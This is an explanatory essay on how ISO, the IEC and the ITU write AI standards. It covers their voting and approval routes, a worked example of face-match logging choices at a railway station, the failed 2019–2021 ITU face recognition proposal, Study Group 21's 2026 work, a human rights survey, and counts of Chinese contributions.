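# How technical standards bodies build values into AI systems

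## What technical standards are, who writes them and how they come to bind

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements for a product, service or process. Standards cover the width of shipping containers, how phones compress video and how testing laboratories are managed. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or buyer requires it. Over the past decade, the same bodies have begun to write standards for artificial intelligence. Some of these specify what an AI system must record while it runs, what it must be able to recognise and what its operator must tell other people about it. These standards affect people who will never read them, such as a traveller whom a camera system has mistaken for someone else.

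Three international bodies do most of the formal standards work: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, founded in 1865), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1906) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1947). The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* lists almost 21,000 standards for ISO, about 7,600 for the IEC and about 6,800 for the ITU. ISO and the IEC are federations of national bodies, one per country, such as BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany and SAC for China. They share a subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42. The ITU, whose standards arm is ITU-T, is a United Nations agency, so its members are mainly governments, though companies can join too. ITU's *Setting the standard* lists 193 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Europe also has its own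 AI committee, JTC 21.

### From proposal to vote at ISO and the IEC

A national body usually proposes a new ISO or IEC standard. Under the current Directives of ISO/IEC (2026), the proposer should supply a first draft, or at least an outline, and nominates a project leader. The committee's active national bodies, known as P-members, then normally have twelve weeks to vote. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least five of them (four in a small committee) commit experts to it. The proposer has a head start because everyone else begins by reacting to its text.

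A working group of experts turns that text into a working draft. National bodies appoint the experts, who sit in a personal capacity and do not represent their country, though this doesn't change who pays their salaries. The group's convenor must also act "in a purely international capacity".

Once the group agrees, the text becomes a committee draft, and national bodies have at least eight weeks to comment on it. The committee must answer every comment. Its chair decides when the committee has reached consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard and to appeal, but they have no veto. The chair can record an objection in the minutes and proceed.

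All national bodies, including those outside the committee, then have twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A draft that needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise, a final draft normally goes to a six-week vote with the same thresholds, and technical changes are no longer allowed at that stage.

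Suppose 40 national bodies vote on a draft ISO standard, 30 of them P-members. The P-members split 20 to 10 in favour, and the ten other bodies all approve. The draft just passes, because two-thirds of the P-members are in favour and exactly a quarter of all votes are negative. It would fail if any one body switched from yes to no, so eleven of the 40 could block it together, although no single country can block an ISO standard.

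Not every "no" counts, however. The tally leaves out abstentions, and also negative votes that come without comments "of a technical nature". Imagine a country that objects to face recognition in public places altogether and writes only that on its ballot. The committee manager would have to query the comment, and if the two sides could not agree, the dispute would go up to the technical management board. It is safer to recast the objection as a remark about an error rate or a data field. That is a real constraint on how anyone can raise a question of values in this system, and it applies before anybody has looked at the merits. (SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, also works under a procedural supplement, ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023), so details can differ for AI.)

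Rich countries take a much larger part in writing standards than poor ones do. In a 2025 survey of 116 national standards bodies, the World Bank and ISO found that those in high-income countries took part in 228 committees on average, compared with 20 for those in low-income countries. Bodies in high-income countries sent an average of 525 delegates to plenary meetings in 2024, while those in low-income countries sent nine. Most delegates from high-income countries came from private companies, while nearly half of those from low-income countries were the national body's own staff. In ISO's information technology sector, about 69 per cent of committee members come from industry and 9 per cent from government.

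### ITU-T's two approval routes

At ITU-T, work on a standard begins with a contribution, which is any document that a member submits to a group for consideration. Standards are developed in study groups, each responsible for an area of technology. If a contribution proposes a new standard and the members at the meeting agree, the proposal becomes a work item with an editor and a target date. Members then send further contributions until the study group considers the text mature.

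ITU members have disagreed over how much support a new work item should need. The draft working methods that ITU (2026) put before its advisory group in January 2026 require backing from at least two members, which could be a ministry and a telecoms operator from the same country. Earlier proposals listed by ITU (2024) include an American one on the handling of new work items and a compromise from Romania, the Netherlands and Germany on the level of support. China Telecom and China's industry ministry opposed extra requirements. In contribution 71, which another ITU (2024) document attributes to them, they argued that having supporters is a condition for starting and that the decision itself should rest on consensus at the meeting.

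Finished texts, called Recommendations, take one of two routes to approval. Those with policy or regulatory implications, or whose scope is in doubt, go through the traditional approval process (TAP) by default. The rest go through the alternative approval process (AAP). Members can switch a text from one process to the other by consensus. Recommendations approved through either process have the same status.

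AAP is a quick process. Under the working text of the rules circulated in ITU (2023), the study group first consents to the draft, and governments and company members then have a four-week "last call" to comment. If nobody comments except to correct typing errors, the ITU treats the Recommendation as approved. Substantive comments lead to revision, a further three-week review or a study group meeting. The meeting seeks unopposed agreement, but if it fails to reach it, the text still passes unless more than one government present opposes it. A single government therefore cannot block the text, nor can a company that no government backs. According to ITU (2024), the January 2024 edition did not change the process.

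TAP gives governments much more control. Resolution 1 of the ITU's standardization assembly (ITU, 2024) provides for a formal consultation to which only governments may reply. At least 70 per cent of the replies must support taking the draft forward. At the study group meeting that follows, a single government delegation can block approval by opposing it. A delegation with milder doubts can attach a reservation to the text, abstain or ask for four more weeks to consider its position. If a delegation blocks the draft, only the assembly can still approve it. The assembly meets every four years, and governments can vote there.

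A text can move from AAP, the fast track, to TAP. If it reaches a study group meeting under AAP, any government present can force the move by declaring that the text has policy or regulatory implications, or that there is doubt about whether it does. ITU's *About AAP* lists a status code for this, "Moved to TAP". So one government, if it reads the draft in time, can comment during last call, press its comments until the draft comes to a meeting, make the declaration and then oppose approval under TAP. A government can use these powers only to stop or slow a text. To get one approved, it still needs the others not to object.

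### How a voluntary text comes to bind

Technical standards come to bind most directly through citation in law. In the European Union, the Commission can ask the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard to support a particular EU law. If the finished text passes review, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that meet the standard then have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take them to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because public authorities must show that a product does not conform. A company may still ignore the standard and show compliance another way, at its own expense and risk. For the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and record keeping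 through logs.

Trade law also gives international standards force, though less visibly. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members that need a technical regulation to base it on relevant international standards, where these exist or are about to be completed. A member may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's legitimate aims, which include national security and human health, but it has to explain why. A regulation that serves such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though others can rebut that presumption.

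This rule is a large part of why states care about ISO, the IEC and the ITU. Teleanu (2021), in *The geopolitics of digital standards*, notes that many participants concentrate on these three because people generally understand their standards to be the relevant ones under the agreement. A country without the staff to write its own rules on, say, video surveillance would naturally start with a ready-made international text.

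Standards can also become binding through procurement. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) points out that standards become mandatory when parties write them into legally binding contracts, and it urges governments to uphold standards in their own purchasing. If a city's tender for 5,000 cameras requires conformity with a standard, every bidder has to comply or drop out, even without a vote in parliament. A manufacturer that has built the required functions for one large customer will often leave them in the product for the next.

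Widespread use can itself make a standard binding. By the ITU's own estimate, 95 per cent of international data traffic runs over fibre-optic networks that follow its standards, so an operator who wants to connect to the rest of the world has little practical choice but to follow them too. The same can happen with a data format. Once most cameras export their records with certain fields, developers write software that relies on those fields, and a buyer who doesn't want them must pay for a special version.

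### One record, five choices

A hypothetical draft standard covers camera systems that compare the faces of passers-by in railway stations with a watchlist. One clause requires the system to keep a "face-match record". The drafters have five blanks to fill in.

They must say what counts as an event. If every comparison counts, the station ends up with a record of everyone who walked through. This helps investigators, and auditors can find out whom the system missed as well as whom it flagged, but it comes at the expense of ordinary passengers, whose movements are now on file. If only matches count, there is no record of passengers the software doesn't flag, so nobody can study the misses afterwards. An even narrower definition would cover only the matches on which a guard acted. That suits the operator, because false alarms that guards dismissed disappear from the statistics, but someone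 who was wrongly stopped then has less evidence that the system is often wrong.

The drafter must also decide which attributes the log records. Time, camera, match score and software version are enough to reconstruct what happened. If the log also includes estimated age, sex or ethnic group, an officer can search it for all the young men of one minority who passed platform 4 on Tuesday, which does members of that minority considerable harm. But without any such field, it is hard to discover from the log that the software misidentifies them more often than other people, and undetected errors harm them too. A drafter could leave the field out and require separate accuracy tests for each group, using volunteers. That protects passengers better, but it costs the manufacturer money and shows less about how the system performs in this station.

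The match threshold looks like the most technical of the five. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and declares a match when the score is above the threshold. Suppose 100,000 people pass through each day and ten of them are on the watchlist. At a loose setting, the system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, producing about 109 alerts, of which about 100 are false. At a strict setting, it catches six and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the others, producing about seven alerts, of which about one is false.

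| Setting | Listed people caught | People wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9 of 10 | about 100 a day | about 8% |
| Strict | 6 of 10 | about 1 a day | about 86% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one finds three more listed people a day and exposes 99 more innocent people to a stop. Measurement can't settle whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on who is on the list, such as missing children or fare dodgers, and on what a stop involves. The threshold also has commercial effects. Different products score on different scales, so a standard that fixed the threshold at 0.80 would favour the company whose scale the committee had in mind. Specifying a maximum rate of false matches would be fairer, but someone would still have to choose the rate.

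If records are deleted after 24 hours, a thief or a curious employee will find little in them, but a passenger who was detained by mistake and sees a lawyer six weeks later will find that the evidence is gone. Keeping records for five years would help that passenger, but it would also help the police search old journeys for reasons nobody had in mind at the time of recording. Everyone else in the log would face the risk of a leak for those five years, and the operator would pay for the storage. The operator could instead delete images within days and keep only a brief note of each alert for a year, which would favour complainants over investigators.

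Finally, somebody has to be able to read the log. If only the operator can read it, the organisation that made the mistake also controls the proof of it. A standard connection that lets police query any station directly saves them time, but it also removes the point at which a station manager might have asked to see a warrant. Letting an independent inspector read the log helps people who were wrongly flagged. Letting those people read it themselves helps them more, though the operator must then check their identities and hide other people's faces. If the manufacturer can read the records too, it can use them to improve its product, but passengers become unpaid test subjects. A clause requiring a record of who had read the log would protect passengers under any of these arrangements.

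The blanks affect one another. If "event" means a match, the threshold also determines how many people are in the file, and the loose setting adds about a hundred a day who should not be there. Leaving a blank empty is also a choice, because it gives the decision to the operator, who has its own interests. Standards commonly do this with sentences such as "The operator shall determine an appropriate retention period."

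### Logging, detecting and reporting

The station example is mostly about logging, which is a duty to record events while the system runs. A duty to detect requires the system to tell one thing from another, such as a listed face from an unlisted one, a child from an adult, or a person running from one walking. A duty to report requires information to leave the system and reach a particular recipient, perhaps the police within ten seconds of a match or a regulator within two weeks of a wrongful arrest.

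Logging, detection and reporting raise different objections. People argue over what a log contains and who can open it. They object to detection because the capability remains in the product. A camera that can estimate ethnic group for one customer can do so for another, and a promise not to keep records doesn't remove the function. Objections to reporting depend almost entirely on who receives the report. A report of a false match protects the public if it goes to a safety regulator, but the same report may harm the public if it goes to the security service.

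One kind of duty can also create another. A line in a data table that requires the log to include "apparent sex" obliges the manufacturer to build software that estimates sex, though the word "detect" appears nowhere. Anyone who reads only the chapter on system functions will miss this requirement. One duty can also exist without another, so an operator can report an incident that no outsider is able to verify because nothing required a log of it, or keep thorough logs that no one outside the company ever sees.

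### The case for neutral engineering

Many people who write standards would find the station example exaggerated. On their view, politics belongs in the law, and the committee only works out how to do what the law has already decided. CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026), an interview published by the European standards bodies, says that in most cases regulation should set the broad outcomes society cares about and voluntary standards should supply the technical detail. The rules at ISO and the IEC fit this view, since experts take part in a personal capacity and comments are expected to be technical.

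Much of this is right. Most clauses in most standards have no significant losers. Nobody's rights depend on whether a timestamp puts the month before the day, but if every manufacturer does it differently, an inspector can't match the records of two stations, and a passenger with a complaint is among those harmed. Common formats help a system's critics as much as its owners. Expertise matters too, because a legislature that tried to write a maximum false-match rate into a statute would probably get it wrong and then take years to correct it. Standards committees would also have a weak claim to act as small parliaments, given who attends them.

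The phrase "technical detail" is misleading, because in the station it covers both the difference between eight per cent and 86 per cent of alerts being right and the field for ethnic group. Teleanu writes that standards have always had a political dimension and that, once built into a technology, they can provide a context for promoting or abusing human rights. The World Bank favours voluntary, industry-led standards in most cases, but even it calls standards essential for aligning technology with "societal preferences", and it blames the absence of some crucial ones on corporate influence or geopolitical competition.

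The view that standards are neutral holds for some clauses and fails for others, often within a single document, depending largely on how specific the governing law is. If a statute fixes retention at thirty days, specifies who may read the record and caps the rate of false matches, the committee has only file formats and test methods left to decide. If the statute requires only "appropriate" records, the committee has to settle those other matters itself.

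## The face recognition proposal at the ITU, 2019 to 2021, and what followed

In 2019, China Telecom, a state-owned operator, proposed that the ITU write a standard for face recognition in surveillance cameras. The proposal went to Study Group 16, which then handled multimedia, and within it to Question 12, which covered intelligent visual systems. The ITU uses "Question" to mean a standing topic and the experts who work on it. The draft was titled "Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance" and had the working label F.FRAVSReqs.

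The fullest account of the text and the dispute comes from Teleanu, who drew on ITU documents and 27 anonymous interviews. Attempts to interview Chinese participants failed, so the proposers' reasons are the least documented part.

### What the draft required

The draft covered public and private users, and its use cases fell into four groups. Under public security, police would search for suspects and confirm their identities. "Key area management" meant checking identities at hotels, airports, railway stations and construction sites. In the third group, businesses would recognise their customers. The last group, "data practical applications", included tracking people who often appeared at certain times and places in a shopping mall, none of whom were on a watchlist or suspected of anything.

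A conforming system would have to find faces in pictures and video and store their features as structured, searchable data. It would accept images from phones, cameras and scanned photographs. It would also perform "dynamic" recognition, which usually means picking faces out of live video.

According to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, the features to be stored included race, skin colour, face style, birthmarks and scars. Whether to log such attributes was one of the five blanks in the station example, and the ITU drafters chose to include about as many as they could. As with the "apparent sex" field, a requirement to store race means that someone has to build software that guesses it. Because the database was meant for retrieval, anyone with access could presumably search by the guessed race.

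The draft also required three types of matching. In 1:1 matching, the system compares two images, such as a traveller's face and a passport photo. In 1:N matching, it compares one image with a library of N images, as when police try to identify a suspect from a picture. In n:N matching, it compares every image in one library with every image in another, so a search can begin without a suspect.

The three types of matching make 1, N and n times N comparisons, and each comparison can produce an error. Suppose the software mistakes one stranger for another once in every million comparisons. A passport gate makes one comparison per traveller, so it will rarely make this mistake. Searching for one face in a library of 10,000 will produce a false match about once in a hundred searches. If an operator checks a day's 100,000 passengers against the same 10,000 faces, the system will make a billion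 comparisons and produce about a thousand false matches. A hotel that only wants to check a guest's passport needs just the first type, but if the standard requires all three, the hotel gets the other two as well.

### The leak and the objections

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported on the ITU's surveillance work, based on leaked documents. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, the main finding was that the equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for face recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The face recognition draft was due to be finished by the end of that year and then go through the fast approval process.

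The story mattered because countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a group concerned with human rights online, told the newspaper that African states tended to go along with China and the ITU because they "don't have the resources to develop standards themselves". Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present".

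It is harder to say how far the Chinese state was behind the proposal. China Telecom is state-owned, so the submission was state-backed, but ownership doesn't show that a ministry ordered it. Other details in Biometric Update's account point to an ordinary commercial motive. Delegates said that companies, rather than governments, increasingly wrote ITU standards, and a source close to the ITU said that the design of a ZTE street-light product closely mirrored a standard the group had proposed for smart street lights. A company that gets its product written into a standard has an advantage over competitors that must redesign theirs. State and commercial motives can also coexist. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described the rise of Chinese surveillance companies as the result of deliberate state investment.

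Critics of the draft, particularly in European countries, said that software able to detect gender, age, race and skin colour could lead to discrimination and to false accusations against members of particular groups. They also complained that the draft did not clearly forbid operators from selling biometric data or passing it on without the person's consent.

Other critics said that face recognition was an unsuitable subject for a technical standard. They argued that the draft went beyond technical specification and into policy by laying down use cases and data requirements. They believed legislatures should decide when face recognition is lawful and with what safeguards, and that a standard was premature because few legislatures had done so.

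These objections have different remedies. If the problem is that the draft includes a field for race and lacks a ban on selling data, the drafters can delete the field and add the ban, and the ITU ends up with a better standard for face recognition. But if safeguards are a matter for legislatures, adding the ban would take the committee further beyond its remit, and the only remedy is to withdraw the text. A government could hold both views, but it had to choose whether to seek revision or withdrawal.

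Some critics also objected to the venue. They said that face recognition belonged at ISO and the IEC, and that taking it to a multimedia group was a way of escaping attention. Participants in standards work told Teleanu that Study Group 16 had dealt with video surveillance for years, so face recognition was bound to come up there once the technology was available. The participants' argument seems stronger, at least on rights. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on biometrics had already adopted more than 100 standards, and Teleanu thinks it likely that surveillance products use some of them, with at least some of the same problems of privacy and discrimination. In 2019, ISO and the IEC had also published standard 30137-1 on biometrics in video surveillance, which refers directly to face recognition. Moving the work to ISO and the IEC would also have made it harder for opponents to stop, because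 no single country can block an ISO standard.

### How the proposal failed

The draft started under AAP, an ITU approval process in which a single opponent cannot block a text. Several member states argued that face recognition clearly had policy and regulatory implications, so the draft should move to TAP, a slower process in which a single government can block it. The ITU confirmed the change in June 2020.

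After that, the draft was unlikely to pass. It could be approved only if no government at the deciding meeting opposed it, and European critics had already said they did not want such a standard. After several rounds of argument in the working party, the ITU discontinued the work item in April 2021.

The best-known attempt by a state-owned company to write an AI standard at the ITU therefore failed. It is better evidence of the influence other governments have in standards bodies when they read a draft and object than of China's influence there, although people still cite it for the latter. It is uncertain how much the leak contributed. The draft was heading for fast approval when the newspaper published its story and was on the slow route about six months later. This timing suggests that publicity helped, but some delegations may have been preparing to object anyway.

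The decision also did not stop anyone from making or selling face recognition. Companies kept developing their own specifications, and a city that wanted the system described in the draft could still buy one. The draft's opponents prevented the ITU from endorsing that system, and with it whatever influence the endorsement would have had on tenders and in countries that adopt ITU texts as policy.

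### The texts that passed

Other surveillance drafts at the ITU were not leaked and are less well known. Teleanu searched ITU-T's programme for 2017 to 2020 for work items with "surveillance" in the title and found 33, most of them in Study Group 16. They were led by editors from Chinese organisations, including China Mobile, China Telecom, Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications.

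| Outcome by November 2021 | Work items |
|---|---|
| Approved | 15 |
| Discontinued | 2 |
| Still under study | 16 |

The two discontinued items were the face recognition proposal and an item on connections between video surveillance and telepresence, a form of video conferencing. The ITU had reached an outcome on 17 items, and the other 15 had passed.

The 33 items included protocols for carrying video and architectures for connecting the parts of a system, much of which is basic infrastructure, so this does not amount to 15 victories for surveillance. Chinese members are among the busiest contributors to ITU-T in general and sell a lot of equipment in this field, so their lead in it is unsurprising. Searching by title also picks up harmless drafts that mention surveillance and misses drafts that deal with it under another name.

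Some of the approved texts do deal with recognising people. Recommendation F.743, which describes video surveillance services, says in a 2019 edition that a system "can optionally provide intelligent image identification, including number plate identification, face identification" and the tracking of moving targets. The system can also optionally raise an alarm when it identifies something. In ITU drafting, "can optionally" means that a product can conform with or without the function.

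F.743.7, also from 2019, sets requirements for surveillance systems that use big data. In one of its application scenarios, users start with an image of a target person and search large amounts of video "according to the facial, clothing colour distribution or body features of the image". This is a 1:N search with the roles reversed, since the system takes one picture and returns every matching appearance in the archive. The scenario illustrates what a system might be for and doesn't oblige anyone to build it.

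These passages are modest compared with F.FRAVSReqs. They leave recognition to the manufacturer and the buyer. The failed draft would have made recognition the subject of the standard and specified which features to store, so the ITU did refuse something it had not already accepted.

But an optional function in a standard is still useful to anyone who wants it. A police force can require bidders in a tender to conform to F.743 and supply the optional face identification, which makes the option compulsory for every bidder. The seller can also point to a United Nations agency that lists face identification alongside number plates as a normal feature of the product. Neither passage attracted nearly as much attention as the failed proposal. Teleanu attributes that attention partly to geopolitics. The titles probably mattered too, since a delegate with little time will open a document called "face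 recognition" before one called "big data enhanced visual surveillance services".

Several of the 16 items still under study in November 2021 described systems that would automatically identify objects, including people, and report the results. Another covered very high-definition cameras on 5G networks, and in one of its use cases the camera would detect when a driver was tired and identify the driver.

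ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018) is a related draft with almost the same title as the face recognition proposal. It has been on the fast approval route without a decision since the ITU registered it in August 2018. Its entry lists no supporting members and marks it as low priority. Recognising vehicles can reveal a great deal about the people in them, since a number plate usually leads to an owner, yet no government seems to have forced this draft onto the slower route. It appears to have stalled for lack of interest, which happens to standards much more often than defeat by human rights objections.

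### Study Group 21 in 2026

The ITU has since moved this work to Study Group 21, where the experts on intelligent visual systems now form Question 7. In July 2026 the study group met in Geneva for two weeks, with 509 participants from 35 countries. Noah Luo of Huawei chaired the meeting, according to the executive summary (ITU, 2026). The vice-chairs come from about a dozen other countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Japan and Brazil. A chair can influence the agenda and when a discussion ends, but cannot approve a text alone.

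The meeting sent 46 texts for approval by the fast route and four by the slow one. It also started 63 new work items and discontinued eight. Governments and companies have four weeks to comment under the fast route, so an official monitoring the study group would have to read more than ten texts a week to check all 46, on subjects from set-top boxes to cultural heritage sites in virtual reality.

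Most of what Question 7 did at that meeting has little to do with recognising people. It finished five texts and started seven.

| | Energy and industry | Video surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Solar farms; electricity substations; underground cable channels; visual inspection in smart grids | Digital-twin models for surveillance systems |
| New | Power transmission corridors; petrochemical plants; architecture for substation inspection; a platform for industrial vision models | Visual agents; large AI models running on the device; several agents working together |

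Eight of the 12 are about equipment. A camera that looks for faults in a substation raises few rights concerns, and a common standard for it may well prevent accidents. The count leaves out 17 drafts that the group revised but did not finish, which the summary lists only by acronym, so the share about equipment could be different across all of Question 7's work.

Every listed editor of the seven new items works for a Chinese company, university or research institute. Several are from State Grid, the state-owned electricity company, and others are from state-controlled PetroChina. These submissions are as state-backed as the face recognition proposal was, but they concern power lines and refineries. State ownership of the company that wrote a draft is therefore a poor guide to whether the draft will harm anyone.

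Dahua leads two of the three new surveillance items, and China Telecom leads the third. One item concerns running foundation models on the device itself. These are large AI models trained on broad data so that they can do many different tasks. The other two concern agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. Older recognition software generally detects what its makers built it to detect, so a reader can learn a good deal about it from a list of required functions. A general model may be able to find whatever a user describes in words, including a person of a certain age or skin colour, even if no clause mentions those attributes. If so, critics of these drafts would do better to ask what requests the system must refuse and whether it keeps a record of them than to search for a field called "race".

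The approval route does not indicate which texts affect people. The one finished text that Question 7 sent down the slow route was about inspecting smart grids. The text on digital twins for video surveillance took the fast route.

Three of the eight discontinued items belonged to Question 7, two on video for industrial networks and one on protocols for point-to-point video surveillance. The other five covered subjects such as AI cloud platforms and software that reads printed text. ITU gives no reasons for dropping them, and nothing in their titles suggests a dispute over rights.

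Standards for watching people have also spread beyond Question 7. At the same meeting, the vehicle experts finished a text on detecting distracted drivers and began another on monitoring a driver's state. The driver can benefit from this monitoring as much as other road users, but much depends on whether the result stays in the car as a warning sound or goes to an employer or insurer.

### The survey on human rights

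In May 2025, the ITU's Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG), which advises on how ITU-T works, asked for a survey of how well the leaders of its study groups understood human rights issues. ITU staff designed the survey with experts from the UN human rights office and sent it in September to about 120 chairs, vice-chairs and secretariat members. The results are based on 55 replies (ITU, 2025). Thirteen came from ITU staff, 23 from governments or regulators, and none from universities.

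Of the 50 people who answered the question, 42 (84 per cent) considered human rights at least moderately relevant to their group's work. Those 42 were only about a third of the people invited, and people who care about a subject are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Twenty of the 50 had little or no familiarity with human rights in technical standards. One respondent wrote of the two subjects, "I think that there is no relationship between them".

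Twenty-eight of 50 respondents said their group took human rights into account when it developed standards. Asked whether the group had any process, guidance or internal discussion to help with this, 16 of 49 said yes, 14 said no and 19 were not sure. If the people who run a group aren't sure whether it has such a process, that process probably has little effect.

One respondent described a Chinese proposal in Study Group 17, which deals with security, that had raised human rights concerns. Specialists whom some governments, such as the United Kingdom's, bring into their delegations concluded that the intention was harmless but the wording was not. They asked China to rewrite the text, China agreed, and the ITU adopted it as X.1451. By this one person's account, critics improved the text and China still got its standard, an outcome the face recognition dispute never reached. That outcome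 depended on having such specialists in the delegations. The same respondent said that the specialists had declined to offer general training because they could not do it properly on that scale.

Another respondent thought that openly harmful texts were rare and that problems usually arose later, when countries implemented a standard. F.743 fits that description well because its face identification function is optional, so a system in one country can omit it while a system in another is built around it.

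Respondents most wanted help that would not change their procedures. Of the 42 who said what support they wanted, 79 per cent chose examples of good practice from other standards bodies, 62 per cent chose training, and 62 per cent chose an AI tool for reviewing drafts. Only 31 per cent wanted expert guidance or outside review, and 10 per cent (about four people) wanted accountability mechanisms.

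The ITU's staff drew up six proposals from these answers:

- checklists and guidance for selected study groups
- training for leaders, delegates and staff
- webinars and exchanges with other standards bodies
- a label for Recommendations that take account of human rights
- a trial of an AI tool that screens drafts for risks
- a member of staff or office to act as a focal point

None of the six would let anyone delay a draft or move it to the slower approval route, as governments did with F.FRAVSReqs. Someone filling in a checklist would probably have noticed a database field for race before a newspaper did. They would be less likely to notice an optional function in a long text about something else, unless they already knew what to look for.

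The proposals went to TSAG in January 2026, together with a study of how other organisations handle human rights. ITU's *Agenda, document allocation and work plan (Geneva, 26-30 January 2026)* (2026) listed the two documents for discussion, and some other items for endorsement or approval. The agenda does not show whether TSAG adopted or rejected any of the six proposals. All 27 EU member states, the EU itself, Georgia, Montenegro and Ukraine submitted a joint response, *Follow up to the Human Rights and Standardization* (2026), which the ITU has not made public. Olivier Alais, the ITU official who was the contact for the survey, also co-wrote a report on a 2026 seminar about the same subject with Dávila González, Killeen and colleagues. Their *Seminar on Human Rights and ICT Standardisation post-event report* describes some initiatives as already under way and sets out the actions still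 needed. TSAG's next listed meeting is in Geneva from 11 to 15 January 2027.

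## What counts of submissions show about state influence

Showing that the Chinese state is shaping standards at ITU-T, ISO or the IEC takes more evidence than a count of submissions. Writing about China and standards relies heavily on figures such as the number of Chinese organisations editing the ITU's video standards, and it usually infers state influence from the claim that Chinese members submit more documents than anyone else. That count is sound for ITU-T, but people outside the committees can barely count submissions to ISO and the IEC.

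### The Exovera study

A 2021 US defence law directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to commission a study of how Chinese policy affects international standards bodies. Exovera produced the study, *A New “Great Game?”* (2022). Exovera belongs to SOS International, a US defence contractor, and its research centre works for the US government and large companies, so Exovera may gain business if officials see China as a threat. The study's figures come mostly from public records, however, so others can check them.

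According to Exovera, Chinese members sponsored or co-sponsored about 29 per cent of contributions to ITU-T study groups in 2012 (448 documents) and 53 per cent in 2021 (1,055 documents). Most of the increase came after 2018, when the share was still about 36 per cent. The American share stayed at around 10 per cent.

By these figures, other members submitted about 1,110 documents in 2012 and about 920 in 2021, so China's share grew partly because they submitted fewer. If they had kept up their earlier pace, China's share would have reached about 49 per cent. Chinese activity therefore explains most of the rise.

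A complete draft standard and a correction to one definition each count as one contribution. Exovera's analysts could see who had submitted each document but usually not what it contained, because the ITU gives the full text only to members. The ITU also removes the names of editors and supporting members from finished Recommendations.

ISO discloses even less. A customer who buys an ISO standard doesn't learn who wrote it, and ISO does not sell the working documents. Exovera tried to reconstruct authorship from press reports and the web pages of individual working groups, but found too little for statistical analysis. No complete public dataset exists for calculating China's share of authorship at ISO.

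### Twenty-three per cent or 65 per cent

Exovera also examined 2,766 ITU-T work items in progress between 2017 and 2022. Chinese organisations appear as supporting members on 646 of them, or 23 per cent. But 1,774 items list no supporting member. Of the 992 that list at least one, Chinese organisations support 65 per cent.

| What is counted | Items with a Chinese supporter | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
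| All work items | 646 | 2,766 | 23% |
| Work items that name any supporter | 646 | 992 | 65% |

Both percentages are correct, so a writer can choose whichever suits the argument. The lower one counts items with blank entries as having no Chinese organisation behind them. The higher one excludes those items, though readers will tend to assume that the pattern holds for them too. The 2018 vehicle recognition draft, for example, lists no supporters, so it counts as non-Chinese in the first calculation and is left out of the second. If Chinese members were behind every blank item, the share would be 87 per cent. Narrowing the range further would require information on why so many entries are blank.

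Neither percentage measures the Chinese share of support, because an item with one Chinese supporter and four from elsewhere counts the same as an item with five Chinese supporters. Exovera lists eight organisations that each supported more than 100 items, and seven of them are Chinese: Huawei, China Unicom, China Telecom, China Mobile, ZTE, the industry ministry and the equipment group CICT. Together they account for 1,344 expressions of support, more than twice the number of items with any Chinese supporter, so they must often have backed the same items.

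That overlap could come from instructions, or from the ordinary interests of three operators that run networks in one country and buy from the same suppliers. Either way, it matters for the ITU's dispute over how much support a new work item should need, because a rule requiring two supporters would hardly slow companies that so often sign up together.

### A second count, from Bern

Sebastian Klotz of the University of Bern built a larger dataset without starting from any one country. *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?* (Klotz 2023) draws on 50,661 contributions to ITU-T study groups between January 2000 and September 2022. Removing those with no clear submitter left 49,076. Klotz then corrected misspellings and variant names, which reduced the number of submitters from 1,686 to 807, including 153 governments. Klotz assigned each of the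 other submitters to the country where it had its headquarters.

The two counts agree closely. Klotz puts the Chinese share at 55 per cent in 2021, against Exovera's 53, so Exovera's ties to the defence industry do not seem to have distorted its main figure. Klotz's longer series also shows a jump from 4 per cent in 2002 to 31 per cent in 2010, so China was already a major contributor before the government programmes that people usually cite to explain its position.

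| Country, 2000–2022 | Contributions | Share | Contributing organisations | Contributions per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16,952 | 35% | 78 | 217 |
| South Korea | 5,963 | 12% | 15 | 398 |
| United States | 4,479 | 9% | 132 | 34 |

South Korea is the most intensive contributor of the three by the measure in the last column. Much of its total comes from one research institute, ETRI, which is also the only non-Chinese name on Exovera's list of eight. Few people describe Korea as taking over the ITU, which suggests that worries about China are based on something other than the number of submissions, such as how people expect the Chinese government to use its influence.

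Five companies (Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom) made almost a quarter of the contributions from all countries. Klotz finds them most active in Study Group 15, which handles optical transport networks and home connections, and Study Group 13, which handles future networks and cloud computing. Half of Huawei's contributions and half of all American contributions went to Study Group 15. Chinese companies were also active in security and in multimedia, the field that covers the 33 surveillance items. But Chinese contributions are mostly about cables and networks, so their total shows little about face recognition or AI.

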